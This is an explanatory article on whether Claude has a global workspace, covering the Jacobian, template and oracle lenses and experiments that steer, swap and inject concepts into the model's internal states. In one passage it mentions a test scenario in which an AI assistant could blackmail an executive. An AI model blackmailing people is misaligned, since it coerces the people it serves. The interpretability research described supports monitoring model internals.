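# Whether language models have a global workspace and prepare their replies while reading the user

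## How a chat model reads a conversation, and what global workspace theory claims

A large language model is a program that continues text, and a chat model such as Anthropic's Claude is a language model trained further to answer users as an assistant. Global workspace theory, which comes from psychology and neuroscience, holds that information becomes conscious when it enters a workspace, a limited shared store that many specialised processes in the brain can read. In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic reported in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* that a small set of Claude's internal states behaves much like this workspace.

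One example from Gurnee and colleagues is a message from a user who has taken 8000 mg of the painkiller Tylenol and shows no sign of knowing that this is a dangerous overdose. The user says the pain is gone and then makes a request. They could read "dangerous" in the model's internal state at the word "is" in that remark, before the request. To do this, Gurnee and colleagues used the Jacobian lens, which scores each token in the model's vocabulary by how strongly an internal state disposes the model, on average, to produce that token now or later.

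The case raises three questions. Does the model have anything that qualifies as a workspace? Does it prepare its reply while it is still processing the user's text? Does it process the user's words differently from its own? The answers can differ. A model could have a workspace that, during the user's message, holds only guesses about the user's next word. It could also prepare a reply in states that are not part of a workspace. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (Ostrow, Qian and colleagues, 2026) explains which internal states the lens detects but takes no position on whether those states belong to a global workspace.

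### From text to the next token

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. A less common word may be split into several tokens. When Claude copies "crookedly", for instance, "ook" is one token and "edly" is the next.

Claude is a transformer, the type of neural network behind most current language models. For every token position a transformer keeps a long list of numbers, a vector, known as the residual stream. At the start this vector encodes little more than which token stands at that position. It then passes through a stack of layers, and each layer reads the vector, computes something from it and adds the result back in. Through a mechanism called attention, a layer can also draw on the vectors at other positions, but only at earlier ones. If h(ℓ, t) stands for the residual stream at layer ℓ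 and position t, each layer makes an update of the form

h(ℓ+1, t) = h(ℓ, t) + f(h(ℓ, 1), h(ℓ, 2), …, h(ℓ, t))

where f is the function that the layer has learned. Nothing to the right of position t enters into it.

After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at position t by a fixed matrix, called the unembedding matrix, to get one score for each token in the vocabulary. It converts these scores into probabilities for the token at position t + 1. To produce a reply, the software uses these probabilities to pick a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

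The backward-only rule makes the Tylenol case interesting because the model computes the vector at "is" from the text up to "is", without the request that follows. A user normally sends a message whole, and the hardware can process all of its positions together, so "while reading" refers to which words can have had an influence and has little to do with elapsed time. Every later position can also use the vectors at earlier positions, provided that an earlier layer has computed what a later layer needs. A danger assessment at "is" could therefore be used in a reply that begins many tokens later.

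The contents of the residual stream depend on the layer as well as the token position. In the last few layers, the stream increasingly represents the token the model is about to predict, so intermediate computation has to happen earlier. Gurnee and colleagues found "dangerous" about 58% of the way through the layers.

### Role labels, base models and post-trained models

Chat software turns a conversation into one token sequence by placing a label before each turn. The user's label and text come first, followed by the assistant's label. In the transcripts that Gurnee and colleagues studied, the label before the reply is the word "Assistant". The model continues from there, token by token, until it produces a token that ends the turn. The software then adds the next user label and message. The model processes both turns with the same layers and weights, and nothing in its architecture is specific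 to conversation. If it does something different on each turn, it has learned to do so from the labels and the kind of text that tends to follow them.

That learning happens in two stages. Pretraining on a large body of general text produces a base model, which predicts what is likely to come next in a novel, a computer program or a transcript of someone talking to an assistant. Further training teaches the model to act as the assistant, producing a post-trained model. A base model can also write the assistant's lines when the text is formatted as a conversation with one, and in the examples that Gurnee and colleagues compared, the two models gave similar replies.

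They differ more in what they have to do with the user's lines. For a base model the user's next word is as much a target as any other, so at "is" it needs a state that helps to predict "gone". A chat model never has to write the user's part. Its predictions at those positions go unused, and Gurnee and colleagues suggest that post-training may turn the positions over to another purpose, namely representing the assistant's own response. (At "is" in the Tylenol message, the base model showed no such sign of danger.)

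Such a repurposing would be a role asymmetry, meaning a difference in what the model's processing is for, depending on who is speaking. A difference in internal states is not enough to establish one, because users mostly ask and narrate while assistants mostly explain, and even a model that ignored roles would process a question differently from an explanation.

### Global workspace theory

The psychologist Bernard Baars set out global workspace theory in *A Cognitive Theory of Consciousness* (1988). It starts from the idea that the brain contains many specialised processors, for tasks such as recognising faces or parsing sentences, which work in parallel and unconsciously. They exchange results through a workspace, which Baars compares to a classroom blackboard and to a television station (passages reproduced in University at Buffalo's *Baars (1988) quotes*, 2009). Processors compete or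 cooperate for access to the workspace, and those that gain it can broadcast a message to all the others able to understand it. No central executive assigns the work. Baars took part of this from computer science, citing work from the 1970s and 1980s on systems in which separate expert programs shared a "blackboard".

Dehaene and Naccache (2001), in *Towards a cognitive neuroscience of consciousness*, tied this psychological scheme to neurons and to a body of experiments. In one experiment, the experimenters flashed a number, masked so that nobody consciously saw it, and then people judged whether a second, visible number was larger than five. The hidden number still sped up the judgement, more so the closer it was in value to the visible one, and it produced activity in the motor cortex before people responded. So unconscious processing can extract meaning and prepare an action.

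Unconscious processing also has limits. Merikle, Joordens and Stolz showed people the word RED or GREEN, then had them classify a string of characters as red or green. Normally a mismatched word slows the response. When 75% of the trials were mismatches, people learned to use the pattern and responded faster on mismatches than on matches, but only if they had consciously seen the word. When the word was masked, mismatches still caused the usual automatic slowdown.

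Dehaene and Naccache tentatively conclude from results like these that three kinds of operation need consciousness: keeping information active over a delay, combining operations in a new way, and acting on one's own initiative. Whether an operation needs consciousness does not depend on its complexity, since recognising a face is automatic despite requiring a great deal of computation, while the trivial calculation 21 minus 8 takes effort.

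Their explanation is a network of neurons with long-distance connections, particularly dense in the prefrontal cortex, that links perception, action, long-term memory, evaluation and attention. Information enters this network when attention amplifies the activity that carries it. Workspace neurons then send signals back to the processor that supplied the information, and the processor's activity sustains theirs. Because this loop reinforces itself, information enters abruptly. In a small simulation by Dehaene and Naccache, a short input passed through a chain of processors and died away, while a slightly longer one triggered lasting activity in the network.

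Neuroscientists now call this transition ignition. *Conscious Processing and the Global Neuronal Workspace Hypothesis* (Mashour, Roelfsema and colleagues, 2020) describes it as the sudden, coherent and exclusive activation of the workspace neurons that code for the current content, which inhibit the rest. The paper cites brain recordings in which responses to perceived and unperceived stimuli diverge 200 to 300 milliseconds after the stimulus appears.

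The workspace is exclusive as well as limited in capacity. *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), one of the commentaries that Anthropic invited on its findings, describes the human workspace as a bottleneck that can attend to only one representation at a time. According to the commentary, this is why attention to one thing can delay the perception of another by hundreds of milliseconds, or prevent it.

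For the purpose of checking a machine, Patrick Butlin, Derek Shiller, Dillon Plunkett and Robert Long, who wrote another of the invited commentaries, characterise the theory by four conditions:

- The system has specialised modules that work in parallel.
- The modules connect to a workspace of limited capacity, which forces a selection by attention.
- The workspace broadcasts its contents to all the modules.
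- What enters next depends on what the workspace already holds, so that it can steer the modules through a complex task.

Butlin and colleagues add that this picture is contested, and probably idealised, even for the human brain. A language model that failed one of the conditions might therefore differ less from people than from the theory's description.

### Access and experience

The word "conscious" covers two concepts that the philosopher Ned Block separated in 1995. Phenomenal consciousness is subjective experience, or what it is like to be in a given state. Access consciousness is defined by function, and a state has it when it is, in Block's words, "broadcast for free use in reasoning and for direct 'rational' control of action", which includes reporting.

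According to Butlin and colleagues, Block worried that experimenters might be measuring access when they thought they were measuring experience. They counted a stimulus as conscious if people could report it, but a person could have an experience and lose it too quickly to report it. Most researchers accept that access and experience are different concepts, but they disagree about whether the concepts refer to different things.

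In 2001, Dehaene and Naccache postulated that the global availability of information is what people subjectively experience as a conscious state, and they maintain that view in their commentary on Claude. If they are right, whether a machine has a workspace bears directly on whether it is conscious. Block disagrees, and on his view a machine could have a workspace without experiencing anything.

Gurnee and colleagues take no position on this, and Anthropic's plain-language summary, *A global workspace in language models* (2026), states that the results do not show whether Claude feels anything. Their experiments concern access, which is also the part that researchers can test in a machine with some hope of agreement, because it depends only on which processes can use a piece of information and for what.

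### Five properties to look for in a language model

Gurnee and colleagues draw five functional properties from the literature on conscious access and ask whether some subset of Claude's internal states has all of them.

1. Report: the model can put the content of these states into words when a prompt asks for it.
2. Directed control: an instruction can bring a concept into these states and keep it there during another task, such as copying out an unrelated sentence.
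3. Internal reasoning: the states carry the unspoken intermediate steps of a problem, and a change to them changes the answer.
4. Flexible reuse: one state can feed many different operations, so that a single representation of France serves for questions about its capital, its language and its continent.
5. Selectivity: only a small part of the model's processing involves these states, and routine work such as continuing a text grammatically can proceed without them.

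The five properties are not equally strong evidence for a workspace. The Jacobian lens picks out states that tend to make the model produce particular words, so some connection with report is built into the method. Control, reasoning, reuse and selectivity do not obviously follow from the method, and the case for a workspace depends mostly on them. All five properties concern function, so a system could have them all and still lack the separate modules and the ignition that the theory attributes to brains.

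There is no obvious reason for a transformer to have the properties of a global workspace. The brain's workspace relies on recurrent loops, and Gurnee and colleagues point out that these have no direct counterpart in a network whose layers run once, in order, for each token. Designers do not build separate processors into a transformer, or a store between them, and pretraining rewards accurate prediction however the network arrives at it. A model could in principle handle each task through a separate pathway, with one circuit leading from France to "Paris" and an unrelated one to "French". A model also needs a short-term store less than a brain does, because attention can fetch what the model computed at earlier positions.

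A global workspace holds only selected information. The residual stream, which every layer of a transformer reads from and writes to, is not selective enough to count as one, because it carries everything, including the part of speech of the current word and the length of the current line in characters. Any claim about a global workspace in a transformer therefore has to be about some privileged part of the residual stream.

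The reason to expect such a part is that a model with a common format for intermediate results can write a result once and have many circuits read it. Suppose that ten circuits can each identify a country and ten others can each do something with one. Linking every pair directly would take a hundred connections, while linking each circuit to a shared format would take only twenty. The advantage is greatest for unfamiliar combinations, because training can't produce a separate pathway for every pairing of a fact with a question. Gurnee and colleagues expect a shared format to help with chains of reasoning, general operations that must work in arbitrary contexts, and questions about the model's own processing. Dehaene and colleagues go further and suggest that a global workspace may be a universal solution to the problem of flexible processing, on which brains and trained networks converge.

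This is a good reason to look for a workspace, but training could also have produced something more piecemeal. In their commentary, Butlin and colleagues raise the possibility that some accessible states are used for arithmetic and others for creative writing, each through its own mechanism and with little influence on one another. Such a model could pass many tests of report and reasoning without having a single shared workspace.

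## The Jacobian lens and the representations it finds

To test whether a transformer has a shared format of this kind, researchers first have to distinguish it from everything else in the residual stream. Gurnee and colleagues began with report because it is the easiest of the five properties to turn into a calculation. If the model can put a state into words, a change in that state must be able to change the words, and a derivative can measure how strong that effect is.

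### From a small change to a list of words

Take the residual stream h(ℓ, t) at layer ℓ and position t, and add a small vector δ to it. The remaining layers carry this change upwards, and attention also carries it to later positions. At the last layer, L, the vector at position t and the vectors at all later positions come out slightly different. For a small enough δ, the difference at a position t′ ≥ t is almost exactly proportional to δ:

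change in h(L, t′) ≈ K δ, where K = ∂h(L, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t)

K is a Jacobian, a matrix of rates of change. Its entry in row i and column j is how much the i-th number in the final vector changes per unit change in the j-th number of the earlier vector. K depends on both the prompt and the pair of positions.

The next step is to average these matrices:

J_ℓ = average of ∂h(L, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t) over prompts, positions t and positions t′ ≥ t

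Gurnee and colleagues averaged over 1,000 sequences of 128 tokens each, drawn from text similar to pretraining data. This gives a single square matrix for each layer, which stands in for everything that the layers above it would do. To read a state h, they multiply it by this matrix and then treat the result as if it were the model's own final vector:

lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h))

Here norm is the rescaling that the model applies to its final vector, W_U is the unembedding matrix, and softmax turns the resulting scores into positive numbers that add up to one. Sorting the vocabulary by these numbers ranks words by how strongly a state of this kind tends to promote them, at the present position or a later one, across many contexts. The numbers look like next-token probabilities, but they do not predict the token at any particular position.

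Computing J_ℓ takes one backward pass (the procedure that traces derivatives from the output back to earlier layers) per prompt for each number in the residual stream. After that, reading a state takes one matrix multiplication. The lens beat the older methods described below with as few as ten prompts. By default, Gurnee and colleagues stop at the second-to-last layer because the last one sometimes adds noise to the readouts.

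### What the averaging does

To complete the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model has to get from a spider, which the prompt doesn't name, to the answer "8". A stronger spider representation should make "8" more likely on this prompt, but on a prompt about phobias it might make "fear" more likely instead. A Jacobian from one prompt mixes the model's general tendency to say "spider" with how the model uses the spider representation on that prompt.

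A very small model makes the arithmetic visible. Suppose that its residual stream holds two numbers and its vocabulary has three words, "spider", "eight" and "fear". At the last layer, the first number is the score for "spider", the second is the score for "eight", and minus the second is the score for "fear". The middle layer uses different coordinates and stores the idea of a spider as a negative second number. From the middle layer to the last, the Jacobians for a prompt about legs (A) and a prompt about phobias (B) are as follows, with a semicolon between the rows:

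K_A = [0, −1; 1, −2]  K_B = [0, −1; 1, 2]  average J = [0, −1; 1, 0]

On the prompt about legs, let the middle-layer state be h = (1, −2). Leaving out the normalisation, the possible readouts are:

| Matrix applied to h | Result | "spider" | "eight" | "fear" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K_A (legs prompt only) | (2, 5) | 2 | 5 | −5 |
| K_B (phobia prompt only) | (2, −3) | 2 | −3 | 3 |
| J (average) | (2, 1) | 2 | 1 | −1 |
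| None | (1, −2) | 1 | −2 | 2 |

Each single-prompt Jacobian ranks that prompt's own answer first. Averaging the Jacobians cancels their opposite effects on "eight" and "fear", and "spider" ranks first with a softmax value of about 71%. Without a matrix, the readout is "fear", which is unrelated to a question about legs and appears only because the middle and last layers use different coordinates.

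Ostrow and colleagues worked out in general which directions survive the averaging. For a direction v of length one, the size of J v is the product of three factors:

- Magnitude is the average size of the effect that a push along v has on the final layer.
- Lag coherence is high if the effect stays the same from one later position to the next.
- Context coherence is high if the effect is the same from one prompt to another.

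In the small model, a push along the spider direction (0, −1) has an effect of size 2.24 on either prompt, but the two effects point in different directions. The context coherence is therefore only 0.45, and the weight, which is effect size times coherence, is 1. A push along (1, 0) has an effect of only size 1, but the effect is the same on both prompts, so its weight is also 1.

None of the three factors depends on how much the model's states vary along a direction. Ostrow and colleagues prove that a direction that survives the averaging can account for any share of that variation, however small. This fits Gurnee and colleagues' finding that the representations picked out by the lens never account for more than 10% of the variation. The theory also implies that the lens favours stable content, such as the topic of a text, over content that changes with every word, such as the part of speech.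 A concept may therefore stay in the readout for many tokens partly because the method selects for persistence.

Ostrow and colleagues tested the theory on two-layer transformers trained on artificial sequences, in which three hidden variables determined the tokens. They varied how long each variable kept its value, how quickly it moved through its possible values and how much its effect depended on context. The lens ranked the variables in the predicted order in almost every run. The theory may fit large models less well, and an average of many different Jacobians may not resemble any one of them. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) describes one proposed remedy, which is to sort each layer's states into eight clusters, average the Jacobian within each cluster and combine the eight matrices.

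Positions also contribute unevenly to the average. In *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026) measured how strongly each position affects each later one and found that a small share of the pairs accounts for most of the total effect. Some of these pairs link a position to itself or its near neighbours, while others involve a few positions that influence much of the later text or are influenced by much of the earlier text. When they built the lens from only the 10% to 20% of positions with the strongest effects, it recovered intermediate concepts better. "Now or later" therefore covers very different distances, which the lens combines in one matrix. As a result, a readout taken during a user's message does not by itself show whether a word relates to the user's next few tokens or to a reply that is still far away.

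### Lens vectors and the J-space

The formula for the lens contains a simpler one. As Gong, Huang and Wang (2026), in *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*, point out, the normalisation divides the scores of all tokens by the same positive number, so it can't change their order. The rank of a token depends only on the inner product of the state h with one fixed vector for that token. Gurnee and colleagues call this the token's lens vector and take it from the token's row of the matrix W_U J_ℓ. (Strictly, the normalisation also multiplies each number by a fixed factor, which Gong and colleagues fold into the vector.)

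In the small model, the lens vectors are (0, −1) for "spider", (1, 0) for "eight" and (−1, 0) for "fear". Their inner products with h = (1, −2) are 2, 1 and −1, the same scores as in the table. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) interprets a token's lens vector geometrically, as the direction in which a small push of a given size raises that token's score the most, to first order and on average over contexts.

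A researcher interested in only one concept can track its score across positions and ignore the rest of the vocabulary. Identifying which concepts make up a state is harder, because many lens vectors point in similar directions and the top of the ranking may contain several near-duplicates. To do this, Gurnee and colleagues use sparse decomposition, in which an algorithm called gradient pursuit looks for a few lens vectors whose weighted sum, with non-negative weights, is as close as possible to the state.

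The J-space consists of all the states that such a sum can match exactly. The number of vectors in the sum must be limited because a vocabulary has more tokens than the residual stream has dimensions, and with enough lens vectors one could usually build any state in many different ways. Gurnee and colleagues usually allow at most 25, because beyond about that number, another lens vector typically improves the match no more than a random direction would. They describe the exact limit as somewhat arbitrary and vary it between experiments.

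In a real model, the J-space is the union of a vast number of cones, each containing all the non-negative combinations of a particular choice of 25 lens vectors. Despite its name, it is not a linear subspace, such as a line or a plane through the origin, because a linear subspace contains the sum of any two of its points and the negative of each. The sum of two states built from 25 lens vectors each may need 50. If the small model allows only one lens vector at a time, its J-space consists of three rays from the origin, pointing down, right and left. These rays contain (0, −2) and (1, 0), but not their sum, (1, −2), or the negative of the spider vector, (0, 1).

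Any state therefore splits into a J-space component, which is the closest point to it in the J-space, and a remainder. For h = (1, −2), with one vector allowed, the component is (0, −2), which uses only the "spider" vector, and the remainder is (1, 0). Researchers can then change one part, leave the other alone and compare the effects on the model's behaviour.

### Changing a concept

A word in the readout does not prove that the model is using the concept on this particular prompt, because the lens vectors come from averages over other text. To test for use, researchers have to change the state and observe what the model does next. The simplest change is steering, in which they add a multiple of a lens vector to the state:

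h → h + αv

Ablation removes a concept by zeroing the part of the state that lies along its lens vector. To suppress the J-space more broadly, Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten most active lens vectors at every position over a range of layers. They kept the vectors for the ten tokens the intact model was most likely to produce next, because removing those might simply have stopped the model from saying its answer.

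A lens swap exchanges two concepts. Let V be the matrix whose two columns are the lens vectors of the concepts, for example "spider" and "ant". The strengths of the two vectors in the state are c = V⁺h, where V⁺ is the pseudoinverse of V, which finds the combination of the two vectors that comes closest to h. If σ(c) stands for the same two strengths in reverse order, the new state is

h + V(σ(c) − c)

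Suppose the lens vector for "spider" is (1, 0, 0), the one for "ant" is (0.6, 0.8, 0), and the state is h = (3.6, 0.8, 5). This state is 3 times the spider vector plus 1 times the ant vector plus (0, 0, 5), so c = (3, 1) and σ(c) = (1, 3). The swap subtracts 2 times the spider vector and adds 2 times the ant vector, which gives (2.8, 2.4, 5). The third coordinate stays at 5 because both vectors are zero there.

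The pseudoinverse matters because lens vectors overlap. Plain inner products would have given strengths of 3.6 for "spider" and 2.8 for "ant", wrongly suggesting that the state contained nearly as much of one as the other. On the prompt about the animal that spins webs, swapping "spider" for "ant" changed Claude Sonnet 4.5's answer from "8" to "6".

### Two earlier lenses

The Jacobian lens is the latest of several methods for turning intermediate states into words. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist proposed an earlier one, the logit lens, in 2020. It applies the model's normalisation and unembedding matrix directly to an intermediate state, skipping the remaining layers. This is equivalent to replacing J_ℓ with the identity matrix in the formula for the Jacobian lens, and corresponds to the last row of the table above.

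The shortcut works well near the end of the network, where few layers remain, but fails in earlier layers, where the model uses other coordinates. According to *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, it fails entirely on some models, including BLOOM and OPT.

*J-Space* (2026), an article on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, compares the two lenses on Gemma-3-4B, an open model with 34 layers, using the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". In the lower layers shown, the logit lens gave possible next words such as "been" and "not". "Spider" and "legs" appeared only after layer 26, and "eight" at layer 29. With the Jacobian lens, "spiders" appeared at layer 21 and ranked first from layer 22 to layer 24, before words such as "legs" and "claws" replaced it.

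Belrose and colleagues introduced the tuned lens in 2023 to correct for the change of coordinates. For each layer, it learns a matrix and a constant vector that make the readout match the model's final prediction as closely as possible. This training makes it the best of the three lenses at predicting the next token, but poor at showing the steps that lead to that prediction.

Gurnee and colleagues applied the Jacobian lens to a prompt where the model has to work out "Mars" before it can answer "red". From earlier to later layers, the lens gave "color", then "Mars", then "red". The tuned lens gave "red" from 38% of the depth onwards. The tuned lens's training rewards using any clue to the final answer, so if an early state makes "red" a good guess, the best-fitting matrix turns that state into "red" before the model has worked out the answer. The Jacobian lens measures how a small change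 in the state affects the output, and isn't rewarded for guessing correctly.

To compare the lenses systematically, Gurnee and colleagues assembled six sets of prompts: multi-step factual questions, associations, multilingual prompts, arithmetic that depends on the order of operations, rhyming poetry and text with typos. Each prompt required a known intermediate concept that appeared in neither the input nor the expected output. They recorded how high the concept ranked in each lens at a position chosen in advance.

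The Jacobian lens did best on all six sets. Its lead over the logit lens was modest for factual questions and associations and substantial for the other four. The tuned lens came last overall and found almost nothing for associations and poetry. On those two sets the readout position was a full stop or a line break, where the next token carries little information about the concept, so a lens that favours the next token is of little use.

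A lens can find a concept without finding the direction that the model computes with, so Gurnee and colleagues also compared the lenses as tools for intervention. On the factual questions, removing the Jacobian lens's vector for the intermediate concept disturbed the output about twice as much as removing the corresponding vector from either of the other lenses. Swaps along its vectors also redirected the answer more often in all three sizes of Claude that they tested. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, goes further and describes the two older lenses as largely lacking usefulness for interventions, but the measurements point to a difference of degree. Gurnee and colleagues consider the logit lens very useful in practice and think that it captures much of the same structure, though less reliably in the earlier layers.

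Yan and colleagues show that if a model's states followed a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, the averaged Jacobian would equal the matrix that best predicts the model's average present and future final states from the current state. The Jacobian lens would then be a kind of fitted predictor, like the tuned lens, but the tuned lens learns only the next-token prediction. Ostrow and colleagues object that real states are far from Gaussian, with a few values orders of magnitude larger than the rest. Yan and colleagues themselves find that the approximation is poor in early layers and improves towards the output. The result therefore gives little reason to treat the two lenses as the same thing in the early layers, where they disagree most.

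### What the readout leaves out

The lens has one vector per token, so it can identify only concepts with a single-token name. If a model recognises a prompt injection (an instruction hidden in outside text to hijack the model), the lens can show this only as the separate entries "prompt" and "injection", and the researcher has to notice that they belong together. For a longer word, the lens may give only the first fragment, such as "phot" for "photosynthesis". Other concepts may have no short name and appear only weakly across many tokens.

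Even a perfect list of words would not record how the concepts relate to one another. From "spider", "legs" and "eight" one can guess that the spider has eight legs, but in a conversation the missing relations can matter more. If "danger" appears in the readout, the user could be in danger, describing danger to someone else or reading a thriller. Gurnee and colleagues think the model may well organise its concepts with some kind of grammar that the lens misses.

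Some readouts make no sense to a human reader. Gurnee and colleagues could not tell whether these come from noise in the averaging, from concepts without single-token names, or from real content they failed to recognise, and did not measure how common such readouts are. In roughly the first third of the layers, nearly all readouts are noise. These layers may contain nothing the model could put into words, or the average over all the layers above may be too crude to show such content.

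Given these limits, the absence of "danger" from the readout while the model processes a user's message could mean that the model doesn't represent the danger, or that it represents it in a form the lens can't name. The lens is designed to find words, so finding them in the readout is weak evidence that the model's own representations are verbal.

### Lenses for longer words and phrases

Gurnee and colleagues built two extensions that can name concepts longer than one token. The template lens works from a fixed list of about 12,700 common words. For each word, Claude writes short passages that lead up to it and stop just before it would appear, without using it anywhere. The researchers run the model on these passages and average its states at the final position. Call this average μ_w for the word w, and let μ and Σ be the mean and the covariance matrix of the states over all the passages.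 The word's vector is then

t_w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹(μ_w − μ)

where λ is a small constant that keeps the calculation stable. Subtracting μ removes what all the passages have in common, and the inverse matrix reduces the weight of directions in which the states vary a great deal anyway. What remains is the direction that best separates the moments when the model is about to say w from all the others.

In a test scenario where an AI assistant could blackmail an executive, the Jacobian lens gave only "black", while the template lens gave "blackmail". Replacing the template vector for Tchaikovsky with the one for Beethoven changed the model's answer about the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake* from "Russian" to "German". On 126 multi-step questions, the Jacobian lens found the intermediate concept less often as its name grew from one token to four, while the template lens did about equally well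 at every length.

The template lens needs a few hundred runs of the model for each word, and someone has to choose the words in advance. Like the tuned lens, it sometimes skips to the answer in early layers. This is understandable because its vectors are based on what tends to precede a word, not on measured cause and effect. A few words kept turning up in unrelated texts, so Gurnee and colleagues deleted them from the list.

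The oracle lens works without the list. It uses two additional models. The first learns to turn any phrase into a template-style vector. The second, the oracle, then learns by reinforcement learning to propose phrases whose vectors, added in non-negative amounts, reconstruct as much of a given state as possible. On Claude Haiku 4.5, the phrases accounted for an average of 31% of the variance of the states, after rescaling to even out the directions.

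In the Tylenol conversation, the oracle's phrases at the word "Can", which opens the user's request, included "this dosage be toxic" and "that's dangerous!". At most positions, the phrases read like predictions of upcoming text. At full stops, line breaks and the ends of messages, they more often read like comments on the situation. Nothing in the oracle's training distinguishes these positions, so Gurnee and colleagues presume that the states differ.

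Phrases like these are much easier to interpret than a list of tokens, but producing them from the state requires training two extra models, which takes far more compute than any of the other lenses. A trained model can also produce a fluent phrase that the state does not support. The oracle lens limits this risk by freezing the model that turns phrases into vectors before the oracle's reinforcement learning begins, so the two models cannot drift into using phrases in ways that depart from their ordinary meanings.

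Gong and colleagues propose the Concept Lens, a method that needs less computation. It takes high-ranking tokens from the Jacobian lens, has the model complete them into phrases given the original prompt, and scores each phrase by how well its representation matches the state. They tested it in five open models on 2,400 prompts, each with a hidden concept several tokens long. The right phrase reached the top ten in 36.6% of cases, compared with 21.7% for the template lens. Most failures occurred because the method never proposed the right phrase. When the researchers added it to the candidates, it reached the top ten in at least 80% of cases in every model.

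## Report, mental control and silent reasoning

To find out what a model uses the J-space for, Gurnee and colleagues usually changed one concept in it, let the rest of the model run as normal and looked at the output. They worked mainly with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and made most of their changes in the middle layers, from about 38% to 92% of the model's depth, which they call the workspace layers.

### Report

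In the simplest test, the researchers asked the model to think of an item from a category, such as sports, and name it in one word. At the colon just before the answer, the lens gave "Soccer", and the model said "Soccer". After a lens swap between "Soccer" and "Rugby" at every token position, it said "Rugby". The researchers repeated this in fourteen categories, picking replacements at random but excluding any already among the model's ten likeliest answers. The replacement became one of the five likeliest answers in 88% of trials.

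The method nearly guarantees this result. Lens vectors are directions that promote words, and at the colon the model is about to say one of those words, so the swap could push "Rugby" into the output without changing any earlier choice of a sport. The result also doesn't show that the J-space matters more for report than the rest of the state, where the model might represent rugby just as usefully.

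To compare the two, Gurnee and colleagues made a vector for each concept without using the lens. They recorded the model's state just before it replied to "Tell me about" the concept, and subtracted the average for 100 other concepts. They then split this vector into a J-space part, built from 16 lens vectors, and a remainder. The J-space part typically accounted for only 6–7% of the variance, but swapping the J-space parts of two concepts brought the replacement concept into the top five in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for swapping the remainders. The 5% fell to zero when they also held the relevant lens strengths at their original values, so the remainder apparently worked only by making later layers write the concept into the J-space.

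In another experiment, Gurnee and colleagues told the model that someone might have implanted a thought in its internal state and asked what it detected. They wrote the start of its reply, which claimed to have detected a thought, and looked at which word the model would supply next. With no intervention, the most likely word was "elephant". The lens had already shown "elephant" during the user's message, at the comma after "If so", which suggested that the model was drawing on the J-space at those earlier positions.

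They tested this by adding a single lens vector, such as the one for "lightning", at every token of the user's turn. Across 100 concepts, the model named the injected one in most trials. It said "lightning" only at the point in its reply where the name of the thought belonged. A lens vector therefore does more than make the model say a word as soon as possible.

The injection experiment also addresses a possible problem with the swaps. Gurnee and colleagues scaled the two parts of a concept vector to the same size before swapping them. But a part with 6.5% of the variance has only about a quarter of the whole vector's length (√0.065 ≈ 0.25), and the remainder is almost four times as long as that part, so the remainder might have done better if both had kept their natural sizes. In the injection experiment, they tried a range of strengths. The J-space part produced nearly as many reports as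 the lens vectors, while the remainder produced few, even at strengths several times larger.

The experiment shows that a state at the user's words can determine one word of a reply many tokens later without changing the text in between. It does not show that the model noticed an intrusion. The opening of the reply already stated that there was one, so the model only had to complete the sentence, and a strongly active concept is an obvious candidate for the missing word. The experiment also does not show what the model normally stores at the user's words, because the researchers put the concept there.

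Naming a concept is also different from knowing where it came from. Dehaene and colleagues cite earlier work from the same group in which a model's explanation of how it added two numbers had little to do with the method it used. They compare this to the explanations people make up for their own choices, though they think the parallel is not yet well documented.

### Holding a concept in mind

To test the second property, directed control, Gurnee and colleagues had the model copy the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall" while concentrating on citrus fruits. They read the lens at "ook", in the middle of "crookedly". "Orange" ranked first over a range of layers, and "lemon" sometimes appeared near it. In other layers, the lens showed words for the activity itself, such as "thinking" and "imagine". The readout changed to "edly", the token the model was about to write, only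 in the last layers.

When the model was instead told to work out 3² − 2, the readout at the same token went from "arithmetic" in the earlier layers to "nine" and then to "seven". In a third task, the model had to silently count the characters in each line of a passage. At the end of a 40-character line, the lens gave "forty", along with nearby numbers such as 39 and 41.

The target word appeared in a substantial share of trials, usually more often in larger models. In the fruit and arithmetic tasks, a trial counted as a success if the target ranked first at any layer and any copied token. This criterion is generous, but without an instruction the success rate was close to zero.

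An instruction to think about citrus fruits also mentions citrus fruits, so the mention alone could bring them into the J-space. Gurnee and colleagues tested this with prompts that mentioned the target without any instruction to think about it. On the fruit and arithmetic tasks, a mention was enough to bring the target into the J-space on most trials, and an explicit instruction to focus on it raised the rate only slightly. Telling the model not to think about the target produced about the same rate as a mention, much as people told not to think of a white bear then think of one. Most of the apparent obedience in these two tasks may therefore be priming.

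But when the prompt described the target as irrelevant to the task, the rate fell well below that for a bare mention in every model tested. So the model can keep a concept out of the J-space, though whether it does depends on how the user phrases the request. Phrasing also affects the line-counting task. On Opus 4.5, the share of top-ranked numbers that matched the true width ranged from 14% to 56% across wordings of the same instruction.

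Better evidence comes from prompts that never name the concept. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model the same short passage after a question asking either for the next word or for that word's part of speech. When it was asked for the next word, which had to be an adjective, the model answered "unacceptable", and "adjective" never appeared in the readout. When it was asked for the part of speech, adjective-related words appeared in the readout at three positions in the passage. The pattern was the same for tense, British or American spelling, register, grammatical number and tone. The question could prime grammatical terms in general, but that wouldn't explain why the correct one appears. These are worked examples, though, and Gurnee and colleagues do not report success rates over a large sample.

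An instruction might also change how the model represents the text itself, in which case the word in the J-space would be a by-product. To check, Gurnee and colleagues gave the model some JavaScript and told it to imagine the code was Python. They measured how active the lens vector for "python" was and the output of a probe, which is a direction fitted to tell real examples of a property from other text. They had removed the probe's J-space part. They did the same for verb tense, part of speech and capital letters, with 24 texts for each property.

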